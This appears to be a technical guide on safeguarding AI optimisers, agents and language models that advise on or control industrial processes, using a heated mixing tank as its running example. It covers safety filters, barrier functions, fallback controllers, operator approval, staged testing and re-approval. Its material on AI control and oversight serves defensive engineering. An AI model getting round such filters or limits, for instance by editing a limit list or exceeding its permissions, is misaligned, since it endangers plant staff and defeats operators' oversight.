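The state comes first because the later checks use it. If the outlet valve drains 50 litres a minute, the tank falls from 35% full to the heater's 30% minimum in two minutes, so a level reading from five minutes ago is too old to use.

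The safety instrumented system is outside this sequence, and neither the AI nor the filter can write to it, so it can still cut the heater's power at 85 °C if everything in the sequence fails.

The filter should run where the AI's account can't modify it. *APEXA* (2026) describes agents that run experiments at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The server that commands the motors runs five fixed checks, including position limits, speed limits and a guard on moves of more than half a motor's range. In 50 hostile scenarios, each tried with four language models, no unsafe command got through. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because fixed code should behave the same whichever model is in use. The scenarios covered eight known kinds of failure, so the result is little evidence that the checks would stop other kinds.

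Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI in OT, recommends a shorter set of checks. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device* (2026), he wants plants to compare AI-generated setpoints with equipment specifications, as control systems already do with operators' input. He also wants them to reject values outside equipment limits, limit how fast values change, flag values outside the normal range, and have a person approve safety-related changes. These checks are sensible for a setpoint, but the tank also needs checks on conditions such as its level.

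### Rejecting or clipping a setpoint of 88 °C

Suppose the tank is making its second product, which needs 70 °C. The operating limit is 80 °C and the maximum rise is 1 °C a minute. The AI proposes a setpoint of 88 °C, which breaks both limits and is 3 °C above the trip.

The filter can reject the proposal and leave the setpoint at 70 °C, or it can clip the proposal, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value. Because of the rate limit, that value rises by 1 °C per minute, from 70 °C up to 80 °C.

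| Time after the proposal | Setpoint if rejected | Setpoint if clipped | Temperature of a full tank if clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70 °C | 71 °C | 70.3 °C |
| 10 minutes | 70 °C | 80 °C | 73.4 °C |
| 30 minutes | 70 °C | 80 °C | About 80 °C |

Clipping keeps the setpoint within both limits, but it heats the tank to the top of its operating range because of a proposal that made no sense. If the AI had misread a manual and the correct setpoint was 68 °C, clipping would move the temperature in the wrong direction. A setpoint above the trip suggests a fault in the AI or its inputs, so the filter should reject it.

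Clipping works well when a proposal is only slightly over the limit. If the optimiser proposes 80.3 °C, using 80 °C instead loses almost nothing. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024), which tested home energy controllers on physical equipment, describes a safety layer that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the two are too far apart, the system can return to a known safe policy. The tank's filter could similarly clip proposals up to 1 °C above the limit and reject anything higher. It should log clipped proposals as well as rejected ones, because otherwise a failing optimiser could go unnoticed for weeks.

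Finding the nearest safe action gets harder when a proposal breaks more than one limit, and the 88 °C proposal breaks two. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that a common shortcut for this calculation assumes at most one limit is broken at a time.

Rejecting a command can itself be dangerous when the AI controls heater power directly, because the last accepted command may stay in force. If that command was 50 kW and the tank holds 600 litres, the liquid warms from 70 to 80 °C in about nine minutes. Each accepted power command should therefore expire after a few minutes unless the AI renews it. When a command expires, the conventional controller should take over.

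### A command that passes every temperature check

Now suppose the tank holds only 200 litres, still at 70 °C, and the AI proposes a setpoint of 71 °C. The value is well below 80 °C and the change is only 1 °C, so the proposal passes every temperature check. But it would switch on the heater with the level at 10%, below the 30% minimum. The exposed element could burn out, and if the temperature sensor were also above the liquid, its reading might hardly change.

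The filter has to compare the level with the minimum and reject the command. Checking the command alone cannot determine whether it is safe, as with the language models that Taukoor and colleagues tested.

The PLC's interlock would also block the heater, and it must remain in place after the filter. Checking the level in both places is still worthwhile because the filter can return a reason to the AI and record the dangerous proposal. An interlock that keeps the heater off without reporting it may hide the mistake.

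### Control barrier functions

A fixed limit on heater power treats 50 kW the same at 70 °C as at 79.9 °C. TR 5469 says that limiting an output as a function of the input is usually unsuitable for systems with dynamics, because the process doesn't respond instantly. It suggests barrier functions as an alternative.

A control barrier function, $h(x)$, measures how far the state $x$ is from a limit. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. For the tank, $h = 80 - T$. The basic inequality, in its simplest form, is

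$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it, so it can approach zero without becoming negative. A filter based on this rule, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, changes the AI's action as little as possible. For a proposed heater power $P_{\text{AI}}$, it solves

$$\min_P \; (P - P_{\text{AI}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

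Substituting the tank's energy balance turns the inequality into a limit on power:

$$P \le k\,(T - T_{\text{room}}) + \alpha C\,(80 - T)$$

The table uses $\alpha = 0.1$ per minute, which permits a rise of 1 °C a minute at 70 °C. It assumes the same heat loss at both levels.

| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise | Power limit, full tank | Power limit, 600 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 1.0 °C a minute | 50 kW (heater's maximum) | 45 kW |
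| 75 °C | 0.5 °C a minute | 50 kW (heater's maximum) | 24 kW |
| 78 °C | 0.2 °C a minute | 31 kW | 12 kW |
| 80 °C | None | 3.6 kW | 3.6 kW |

At 80 °C, the heater may only replace the heat that the tank loses.

*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) explains that a higher $\alpha$ restricts the controller less but makes the filter more short-sighted. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter would allow 600 litres at 78 °C to warm by 1 °C a minute. If it checked only when the AI acted, every three minutes, the tank could reach 81 °C before the next check. The filter should therefore run much more often than the AI. In the home energy tests, the safety layer ran every five seconds, while the controllers above it could work in 15-minute steps.

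The inequality is easy to apply once someone has a valid $h$. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is finding one that works with the limited inputs available. The tank's $h$ works because the liquid cools whenever the heater is off. If a reaction in the liquid released 10 kW, the tank would keep warming at 80 °C even with the heater off, and no permitted action could stop it. The engineer would have to add cooling or set the limit below the temperature at which the reaction heats the liquid faster than it loses heat.

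A valid filter can still leave the process in a bad state. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that such filters can make a process oscillate or settle in an unintended state. If the AI keeps commanding 88 °C, the filter will bring the tank to just below 80 °C and hold it there. Every command that reaches the heater is permitted, but the product may be ruined and the tank is only 5 °C from its trip temperature. At some point the plant has to take control away from the AI.

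### Switching to a trusted controller

The simplex architecture does this with three parts: an advanced controller, a simpler trusted controller and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the trusted controller may trade performance for safety. At the tank, the trusted controller could be the ordinary temperature controller that the plant used before it bought the optimiser.

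The monitor must switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. With 600 litres in the tank, full power raises the temperature by up to 1.2 °C a minute. A monitor that checks every three minutes would have to switch at 76.4 °C, because the liquid could warm by 3.6 °C before the next check. One that checks every second could wait until much closer to 80 °C, leaving a small allowance for heat stored in the element. Switching too early loses the benefit of the AI. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) treats finding a rule that is safe but not too cautious as the central design problem.

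The rule for returning control to the AI also matters. If the AI regained control of the heater as soon as the temperature fell below 76.4 °C, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. The plant could instead return control only after the tank has cooled to 72 °C and an operator has looked at the cause.

TR 5469 suggests using barrier functions to trigger such a switch, since they don't steer a process back towards safer conditions on their own. The report also allows a simpler backup, such as turning the power off. Turning the power off works for the tank's heater but could be disastrous for the cooling pump on a hot reactor.

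Plants also need to test the trusted controller, because a conventional fallback can be unsafe, as it sometimes was in the simulations by Jang and colleagues. The trusted controller may share a temperature sensor with the AI, in which case a false reading would give both the wrong temperature.

The ordinary controller should take over first when an AI system fails, so that the safety instrumented system isn't the routine fallback. Vyas and colleagues hand control to "the safety system" if their agents find no safe plan in time. If that meant the tank's trip, every slow reply from a language model would add a demand on the safety instrumented system.

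### How a filter affects violations and performance

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) measured both effects in a simulated power network with two batteries. The batteries had to hold enough charge to keep the network running if it lost its outside connection. One learned controller trained with a safety layer that corrected its actions, and another trained without one.

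The controller without the layer still broke the charge limit after its reward had stopped improving. The controller with the layer always met the limit and performed better. When the experimenters removed the part of the layer that protected the reserve, this controller began to break the limit too, though slightly less badly than the one trained without the layer. Training with the layer evidently improved the controller, but it still needed the layer to meet the limit.

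*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) reports a similar pattern with voltage limits. A safety layer that corrected unsafe actions led to faster learning and lower costs than a penalty in the reward. (Penalties can also fail outright. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025), a penalty of 100,000 didn't stop a learner from exceeding a simulated reactor's temperature limit during training.)

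These results favour training a policy with the filter it will have in service. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) says that a policy trained without one may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions and lose performance through constant corrections. It proves that training with a filter leads to the best policy within the limits, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts nothing else. Real filters rarely meet that condition. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it only imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI.

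Joo and Kim give an example of that drawback on real equipment. The permitted range for the supply-air setpoint was wide enough to warm the test chamber by about 1 °C. A 3 °C limit on the total change reduced this to about 0.5 °C, but the task was to raise the temperature by 0.6 °C. One run ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept requesting a larger change. In another run, the filter refused a command for the wrong setpoint, and the agent changed the right one ten seconds later. Joo and Kim made no runs without the filter, so their results can't show how many violations it prevented.

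### What a filter can't catch

**False sensor data.** If the tank's temperature sensor reads 10 °C low, a filter with an 80 °C limit will let the tank heat to 90 °C. The trip should stop the heating at 85 °C, and the check on heater power may reveal the fault sooner.

A filter can enforce the wrong limits after equipment changes. For example, if a new heating element needs a minimum above 25% but the filter still has the old element's 20% minimum, it will approve heating at 25%. Someone should own the list of limits, and it should be reviewed whenever the equipment changes. The AI's account must not be able to edit the list.

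**Harmful actions inside the limits.** If the product spoils above 74 °C but the filter allows up to 80 °C because that is the equipment's limit, a setpoint of 77 °C will pass the filter and ruin a batch. The filter also needs to limit how often the heater switches on and off, to protect its relay.

If an AI system gives bad advice in a chat window, such as "set it to 79 °C", and an operator types the value into the supervisory system, the change comes from the operator's account. A filter that checks only the AI's account will miss it, so the same limits should apply to every source of setpoints. No software filter can stop someone from bypassing the trip by hand.

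**Frequent trips.** Even if a filter keeps every command within limits, the AI might run the tank so close to 80 °C that small disturbances cause trips. At one trip a month, the tank would overheat about once every eight years instead of about once every 1,000 years. The plant should count trips and filter interventions, and investigate if either becomes more frequent.

### Human approval

A person can notice some of these problems, such as a setpoint that suits the equipment but not the product. CISA and its partners advise limiting active control by AI when no human is in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

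An optimiser that acts every three minutes makes 160 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If an operator spends two minutes checking each one before approving it, the checks will take more than five hours. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the operator will encounter one about every six shifts, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. An operator cannot reasonably be expected to give each proposal full attention. The filter should handle routine proposals and refer only unusual ones to the operator, such as those with values outside the normal range.

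The operator's screen should show the old and new values, the current temperature and level, and any check that the proposal came close to failing. If nobody answers in time, the proposal should lapse. Even after approval, the filter has to check the command again just before it runs. If the software sends a heating command ten minutes after approval, the tank may have drained below the heater's minimum level by then.

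Misra and colleagues propose a useful rule for deciding when an AI system should need approval. The system's authority may narrow when evidence is poor or conditions are abnormal, but it can't expand just because the model's output indicates that wider action is necessary. At the tank, an optimiser that normally changes the setpoint without approval could need it whenever the level sensor is in doubt.

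There is little direct evidence on how well process operators check AI proposals. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed a policy's recommendations for six months, and some later asked to stop it, which suggests they were paying attention. But the policy was new and many people were watching it, so this doesn't show how carefully operators would check it after years without a problem. The simulator test with planted wrong answers would also work for proposals.

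Operators also have to be able to run the plant when they reject the AI or it fails. Only 15% of practitioners in the SANS survey were confident they could run by hand for more than 48 hours, and another 34% said they were partly capable. Their security chiefs were more optimistic. According to Help Net Security, all who answered expected to keep operating through a complete compromise of their office IT, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Fewer security chiefs were surveyed, and the questions concerned cyberattacks rather than AI, but the disagreement suggests that many plants haven't tested their fallback.

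Practice is the obvious remedy. Leaders said that only 58% of their tabletop exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to take part, while 83% required office IT security staff. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SANS recommends annual tests with the operators who would run the plant by hand. CISA says staff should also practise checking AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. At the tank, operators could run one batch a month with the optimiser off and compare the screen with a dial thermometer.

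### One-way data transfer and network zones

The most reliable way to stop an AI system from writing to a plant is to give it no route in. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer and audited staging areas for data that has to reach the business network. A data diode enforces one-way transfer with hardware that carries signals in only one direction. A cloud model that predicts heater failures can then receive the tank's readings, but an intruder who takes over the model can't use that link to reach the PLC. One-way transfer doesn't protect against wrong advice, because people can still act on the model's output in the plant.

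It also rules out closed-loop control from outside. An optimiser that changes the setpoint needs either a place inside the plant network or a permitted connection into it. The usual framework for this is IEC 62443, a series of international standards on industrial control system security. It groups equipment into zones and controls the connections between them, called conduits. The tank's PLC and operator screen might form one zone, the safety system another and the optimiser a third. The only conduit from the optimiser would carry only the proposed setpoint to the filter.

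Scott Reynolds, a former president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that a plant following these standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits allow only the communication that the plant explicitly permits, so they block AI from connecting outside its zone without permission. This is a good defence when, as often happens, a vendor adds an AI feature to a controller and the feature contacts the vendor's cloud without the plant's knowledge.

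A permitted connection can carry a harmful value. A firewall that allows the optimiser to send 72 °C will usually allow it to send 84 °C as well, since both are valid messages from an authorised account. IEC 62443 covers more than network boundaries, but no general standard can supply the right temperature limit for a particular product, so the plant's engineers have to work it out and put it in the filter.

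Ordinary settings can do serious damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that an intruder destroyed the compressors in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system by changing valve positions. According to the article, sending such commands is easy, but knowing which settings will break the machinery is a scarce skill. The attack did not target an AI system, but an AI with write access to similar valves could send the same settings by mistake.

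Monitoring can catch some of what the filter and the firewall allow. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation says in the same Food Engineering article as Reynolds that unexpected changes to process variables can be a sign of compromise even when they come from authenticated accounts. If the tank's optimiser has requested temperatures between 68 and 72 °C for a year and suddenly requests 79 °C, the plant should hold the request until someone finds out why.

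## Testing, accepting and re-approving each kind of system

Owners can't find every fault in an AI system before switching it on, but they can arrange their tests so that most faults appear while they are still harmless. CISA and its partners advise owners to start on equipment set aside for testing, move to realistic systems outside production, and continue testing in production only after enough of these tests have gone well. The first tests can be quick and crude, so that developers find and fix obvious faults sooner.

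### Six stages from recorded data to live control

The table applies this order to the mixing tank's setpoint optimiser and adds shadow mode and advisory use before the optimiser gets any control. In the hardware-in-the-loop stage, the optimiser and its safety filter run with a real PLC while a computer simulates the tank. The conditions and job titles are examples. In a small plant one person may do several of these jobs, but nobody should approve a model they trained.

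| Stage | Start when | Stop when | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test on recorded data | The safety engineer has fixed the list of hazards, the operating range and the pass marks | Dangerous errors exceed their pass mark, or test data turns up in the training data | A test engineer who did not train the model |
| Simulation | The simulator reproduces plant records that nobody used to build it | The simulated tank breaks a limit, or the policy acts where nobody has checked the simulator | Process engineer |
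| Hardware in the loop | The test PLC has the same firmware, program and filter as the plant's | The filter passes a forbidden command, or the fallback takes over too late | Control engineer |
| Shadow mode | A login test shows that the optimiser has no write access | The filter would have rejected more than one proposal in 100, or live data leaves the tested range | Process engineer |
| Advisory use | Operators have caught planted wrong proposals on a training simulator | An operator accepts a harmful proposal | Shift supervisor |
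| Limited closed-loop control, with setpoints from 59 to 61 °C | Operators have practised returning to ordinary control, and the safety engineer has signed the assurance case | The tank leaves 57 to 63 °C, or an operator wants to stop | Plant manager, though any operator can stop it |

Pass marks have to be set before testing, because a team that has spent six months on a model will be tempted to accept its results. After a stop, the system goes back to the earliest stage whose results the repair has invalidated. For example, a retrained policy goes back to the offline test, while a corrected network setting may only need another week in shadow mode.

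### What the stages can't show

Shadow mode reveals little about a policy. Suppose the optimiser proposes 62 °C at midnight to store cheap heat. The ordinary controller, still in charge, holds the tank at 60 °C, so three minutes later the optimiser starts again from 60 °C. In 30 days it makes 14,400 proposals, all from states that the ordinary controller produced. Engineers learn whether the data arrives on time and whether the proposals look sensible, but not how the tank would respond to those proposals or what the optimiser would do after heating the tank itself.

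An agent has the same problem within a single task. If it asks to open the outlet valve and the valve stays shut, the next level reading won't match its plan, and engineers will learn little from the rest of the run about how the agent would behave in service. They can instead connect the agent to a simulated tank, where its commands have effects.

Shadow mode suits fault predictors and soft sensors much better, because the process would have done the same thing without them and engineers can later check the predictions against actual breakdowns or laboratory results. This may take a long time, though, since a generator that breaks down eight times a year will break down only about twice in a three-month trial. Running an anomaly detector in shadow mode gives a good estimate of false alarms, but there will probably be no real faults during the trial, so engineers still have to inject some.

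Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds little for a language-model assistant that has no connection to the controls. A more useful test is to insert wrong answers during a training-simulator session and count how many the operators catch. Generated PLC code can run in a second PLC that receives live inputs but has its outputs disconnected. Engineers can compare it with the old program, but once the two programs disagree, the inputs reflect how the process responds to the old program rather than the new one.

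Simulation is the only stage that can safely show a policy's effects over many steps, so the simulator itself must be checked. TR 5469 lists four things to establish before relying on a simulator: that it suits the purpose of the test, can reveal faults, has correct code, and reproduces real data. Engineers could check that it can reveal faults by deleting the low-level check from the tank's filter and confirming that the simulated tests then fail.

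Jang and colleagues compared their papermaking simulator with production records they had held back, checking the spread of each reading, how readings followed one another over time, and the response to a sudden change in a control. The response matters most for a policy because it shows the effect of an action. When engineers fitted the ETA Research Factory's simulator to plant data, several of its parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges. Lademann and colleagues take this as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. A buyer can ask whether any parameters in a supplier's simulator also ended up at the edge of their ranges.

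TR 5469 also recommends running the same scenarios at every level of testing. If the tank peaks at 64 °C in simulation and 67 °C with the real PLC in the loop, the extra 3 °C comes from something the simulation left out, such as a delay in the hardware.

### Five problems with verifying a learned model

Engineers normally verify a control program against a specification. TR 5469 gives five reasons why this works badly for models built from data, and discusses them for Class II systems at usage levels A1 to C.

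The most basic problem is that a learned policy has no specification written beforehand. For an ordinary program, "heater off below 30%" is a written requirement, and a reviewer can find the line of code that implements it. A learned policy has training data and a reward in place of requirements, so if it heats at 25%, nobody can point to the statement it violates or the parameter that is wrong.

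Engineers also can't test a learned policy's safety measures separately. In conventional control code, an interlock and a rate limit are separate, so correcting one usually doesn't affect the other. But if engineers add training runs with the tank at 600 litres to make the policy more careful when the level is low, retraining adjusts the same parameters that control its behaviour when the tank is full, and it may now overshoot there. Engineers therefore have to repeat every test after each correction, including tests for hazards that seem unrelated.

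Test coverage of a neural network is also limited. A tester can run every branch of the heater interlock because it has only a few, and each corresponds to something in the requirement. A neural network has no such branches, and trying every combination of ten values for each of 12 inputs would take $10^{12}$ tests, or about 32 years at 1,000 tests a second. TR 5469 suggests judging the test data by other criteria: whether it includes every identified hazard, whether it covers the reasonable variations of each, whether there is enough of it, and whether the results stay stable when the inputs vary slightly.

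A system can be unpredictable without being random. A fixed policy may give the same output every time for a level of 40% and a temperature of 61 °C, yet nobody can work out what it will do at 62 °C without running it. Repeating a test therefore shows only that the policy is consistent for that input, and doesn't show how it behaves for others. A language model is usually random as well as unpredictable.

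The fifth problem is drift, which can make a model wrong after it has passed every test. One response to all five problems is to examine how the developers chose the data, trained the model and recorded their decisions. According to TR 5469, this can be expected to reduce the risk where testing is incomplete. Such an examination can show that the developers worked carefully, but for a system that can write to a plant, a limit that holds regardless of what the model does is stronger evidence.

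### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean trials, the data supports a failure probability below 1%. Each failure raises the number of trials needed for the same conclusion.

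| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials to support 1% | Trials to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 630 | 6,300 |

The number of trials has to be fixed in advance. A developer who retrains after every failure and starts a new series of 300 trials will probably get one without failures eventually. If every version's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40%.

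Trials are also easy to miscount. The optimiser makes 3,000 decisions in just over six days, but these aren't independent trials, because a full tank takes two hours to cool by 2 °C and successive decisions meet almost the same conditions. Counting each day as one trial is more reasonable, and 300 clean days then support a failure rate below 1% a day, which still allows more than three failures a year.

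The useful measure for the trip is demands per year. A year without a demand supports only a rate below about three a year. To show by operation alone that the optimiser causes no more than one demand in ten years, the plant would need 30 years without a demand. Ten identical tanks could accumulate those 30 years in three, although they would all operate under the same electricity prices. A simulator could run 30 years much faster, but the result would apply only to the simulated tank.

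The trials must also be representative, which means they contain few rare conditions. If the tank is below 35% full on one day in 100, then 3,000 simulated days include about 30 such days. Even with no failures on those 30 days, we could conclude only that the failure rate on low-level days is below about 10%. TR 5469 suggests including low-probability, high-impact events more often than they really occur, in proportion to their risk. Running 300 extra low-level days without a failure would lower that bound to about 1%. The results for low-level days need to be reported separately, because adding them to the others would make the average meaningless.

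The calculation no longer holds when conditions change, because $p$ depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the optimiser fails on 5% of days when the tank runs low and never on other days. If the tank runs low one day in 100, the optimiser fails on 0.05% of days. If a new product makes the tank run low one day in five, the optimiser fails on 1% of days. In simulations by Jang and colleagues, even a 10% shift in conditions raised the share of unsafe deployments from 4.4% to 7.2%. When they applied their test to a process it wasn't built for, the share rose to between 12% and 15%, so a good result at a sister plant isn't enough.

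Attackers break it more completely because they choose the conditions. If one price pattern in 100,000 makes the optimiser misbehave, 3,000 random trials have only a 3% chance of including one. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for one and then send it every night. The failure probability under attack may be close to 1, however many random tests the system has passed. Evidence that the system can withstand attack has to come from people trying to break it, and from limits on what it can do when they succeed.

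### An assurance case for the tank's optimiser

An assurance case connects each safety claim to its evidence and should include what would show the claim to be wrong. For the optimiser, the main claim could be that it causes demands on the tank's 85 °C trip no more often than the ordinary controller did, about once in ten years. The case applies to one tank, one recipe at 60 °C, and named versions of the optimiser, filter and PLC program.

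| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only setpoints from 55 to 65 °C reach the controller, and at most ten changes a day | Proof of the filter's limits, and hardware-in-the-loop tests with hostile proposals | Another account or screen that bypasses the filter |
| Within those limits, the ordinary controller keeps the liquid below 70 °C | Tests of the worst permitted setpoint changes, at 600 and 2,000 litres | A temperature sensor that reads low |
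| Ordinary control resumes when readings are invalid or proposals stop | Unplugging sensors and the network during tests, and drills with operators | A fault that also disables the ordinary controller |
| The optimiser's account cannot alter the filter, interlock or trip | Login tests and a review of network rules | Stolen engineering credentials |
| Staff will notice if any of this stops being true | Monthly counts of trips and rejected proposals, with a named reviewer | Nobody reading the counts |

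The case relies on parts that engineers can test directly. It does not claim that the optimiser makes good decisions, because supporting that claim would need decades of operating evidence. Most of the evidence would still apply to a new version of the optimiser. The savings are a separate claim, because a bad optimiser can satisfy every row and still cost more than it saves.

The second row is probably the weakest. With a setpoint of 65 °C, a sensor that reads more than 5 °C low makes the claim false, and one that reads 20 °C low lets the tank heat to its trip point. The case should therefore include the check on heater power and evidence that the check works. Someone who did not write the case should look for similar problems before the safety engineer signs it.

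### How the case changes with the technique

For a system that can't write to the process, the argument has to rest on what people do with its output or on the accuracy of that output.

| Technique | Claim that carries the case | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault predictor | It catches a stated share of failures early enough to act | Results for each type of failure, on unseen machines and a later period | Overall accuracy |
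| Soft sensor | Its error stays within a stated margin, or it gives no estimate | Laboratory samples near the edges of the operating range | A low average error in steady operation |
| Anomaly detector | Operators get an alarm in time and still trust it | Injected faults, and false alarms per shift at the same plant | A score on a public testbed |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | The process stays within limits whatever the policy proposes | Tests of the filter and the fallback | Reward earned in a simulator |
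| Language-model assistant | Operators can catch its mistakes in the time they have | Planted wrong answers, with a time limit | A general exam score |
| Generated PLC code | The program satisfies properties that an engineer wrote independently | A proof, and tests that compare outputs after every scan | The share of programs that compile |
| Agent | No sequence of tool calls can exceed its permissions | Logged calls from hostile tests, and login tests with its account | Refusals in the chat |

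In a product that combines techniques, one row can depend on another. If an agent reads the by-product soft sensor before choosing a setpoint, an error in the sensor becomes an error in a command, so the agent's case should include the sensor's margin.

### Monitoring for drift

TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for the same inputs changes. Its example of concept drift is a model that judges how close a worker may stand to a machine. If the machine speeds up, the safe distance grows, even though the distance sensor works as before. At the tank, a replacement temperature sensor with a different offset causes data drift, while an ingredient that produces more by-product at the same temperature causes concept drift.

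Comparing live inputs with the training data can catch the new sensor, but only laboratory results can reveal the new ingredient. In the earlier example, the ingredient shifted the soft sensor's signed error by 3.6 mg per litre. If single laboratory comparisons scatter with a standard deviation of 2 mg per litre, the average of four has a standard deviation of 1, and an alarm set at three times that has about a 73% chance of catching the shift. Collecting four samples takes a month if the plant samples weekly and four days if it samples daily. A plant should choose its sampling rate based on how long it can tolerate a wrong estimate.

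For a predictive-maintenance system, CISA and its partners suggest a control chart of the model's own predictions, ideally on the screens operators already use, and a log of every input and output. This costs little and needs no laboratory. But a jump in predicted failures may mean either that the model has drifted or that the machines are wearing out, and somebody has to inspect a machine to find out which.

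For policies and agents, engineers can use the number of rejected commands as the drift alarm. For a language model, they can ask the same 50 questions every week and investigate any answer that changes. Whatever the measure, the agencies advise setting in advance the threshold for returning to non-AI control. A soft sensor, for example, could automatically switch to "no estimate" when its drift alarm goes off.

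### What triggers re-approval

CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new plant data. This conflicts somewhat with TR 5469, which limits learning in service. A plant can reconcile the two by collecting data continuously but retraining offline, so that each new version goes through approval before it runs.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
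| Retraining | Every test of the model, but not tests of the filter | Offline test |
| Supplier's model update | The same, and the plant may not know what changed | Offline test |
| Changed prompt | All tests of answers and tool calls | Offline test |
| New or changed tool | Permissions, and combinations with existing tools | Login test, then simulation |
| New or moved sensor | The model's inputs and the filter's validity checks | Offline test, then hardware in the loop |
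| Process change, such as a new recipe or heating element | The hazards, the limits and the simulator | Review of hazards, then simulation |
| Changed filter or PLC program | The safety argument itself | Hardware in the loop |

Small changes can matter a lot, including prompt edits that look like changes to a setting. Cartagena and Teixeira found that new instructions alone could transform a model's tool calls. Changes outside the plant can matter too. Lademann and colleagues include new energy pricing among the changes that may require a revised simulator, a new search for good training settings and a retrained policy. The tank's optimiser would need re-approval after a new electricity tariff, even if the tank itself had not changed.

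Requiring full re-approval for every change would make people avoid or hide changes, so the plant should agree in advance which changes count as minor. Correcting a spelling mistake in an alarm label needs no test. For anything that could alter an output, an engineer can first replay a fixed set of recorded inputs through the old and new versions. If any output differs, the change needs the re-approval set out in the table. If all outputs match, that is decent evidence that a software patch is minor, but weaker evidence for a retrained model, which may behave differently on inputs outside the set.

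The plant should keep the last approved version and practise restoring it, because an update can fail halfway. It should also add every incident to the test set, which TR 5469 recommends as a way to improve the scenarios over time. If developers have used an incident for training, it no longer belongs in the test set.

### Terms to agree with suppliers

A plant can't re-approve a change it doesn't know about, so change control depends on the contract requiring the vendor to disclose changes. CISA and its partners recommend requiring the vendor to disclose ordinary software vulnerabilities and any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An explicit requirement is useful because a vendor might not regard a wrong answer about an interlock as a vulnerability.

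The contract should also require advance notice of changes to the model, its instructions and its tools. The notice period has to be at least as long as the plant's re-approval procedure. If re-approval takes ten weeks, a plant given 30 days' notice must either run an untested version for nearly six weeks or turn the system off for that time.

Version pinning solves this by keeping the plant on a named version until it accepts another. The name must identify the exact model, because some suppliers replace the model without changing the product name. A pinned version may miss security fixes, so the supplier should deliver software patches separately from model changes where it can. Where it can't, for instance because it is retiring a hosted model, the contract should specify how long the old version stays available.

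The same contract should give the operator the right to turn AI features off. To test this, the plant should switch a feature off, run a batch without it, install an update, and check that the feature is still off. For cloud services, the agencies recommend clauses on who handles a security incident and what the plant can audit. The plant will need the supplier's logs to investigate an incident, so the contract should give it access to them and set how long the supplier keeps them.

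### Legal duties in the European Union and elsewhere

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. Products must meet the regulation's requirements before they go on the market or into service, so it mostly binds manufacturers, but a plant that builds a machine for its own use may have to meet them too.

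The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed them. The National Law Review reports that duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

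To avoid overlapping rules, lawmakers have moved machinery to a separate route. Most of the AI Act's technical duties will no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until August 2028, the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to help show compliance.

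Much depends on whether the AI is a safety component. According to the introduction to the European Union's amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system intended only for purposes such as optimising performance, assisting users or automating tasks has no safety function. A model that decides when to cut the tank's heater power would therefore have a safety function, while an optimiser sold to reduce energy costs probably would not.

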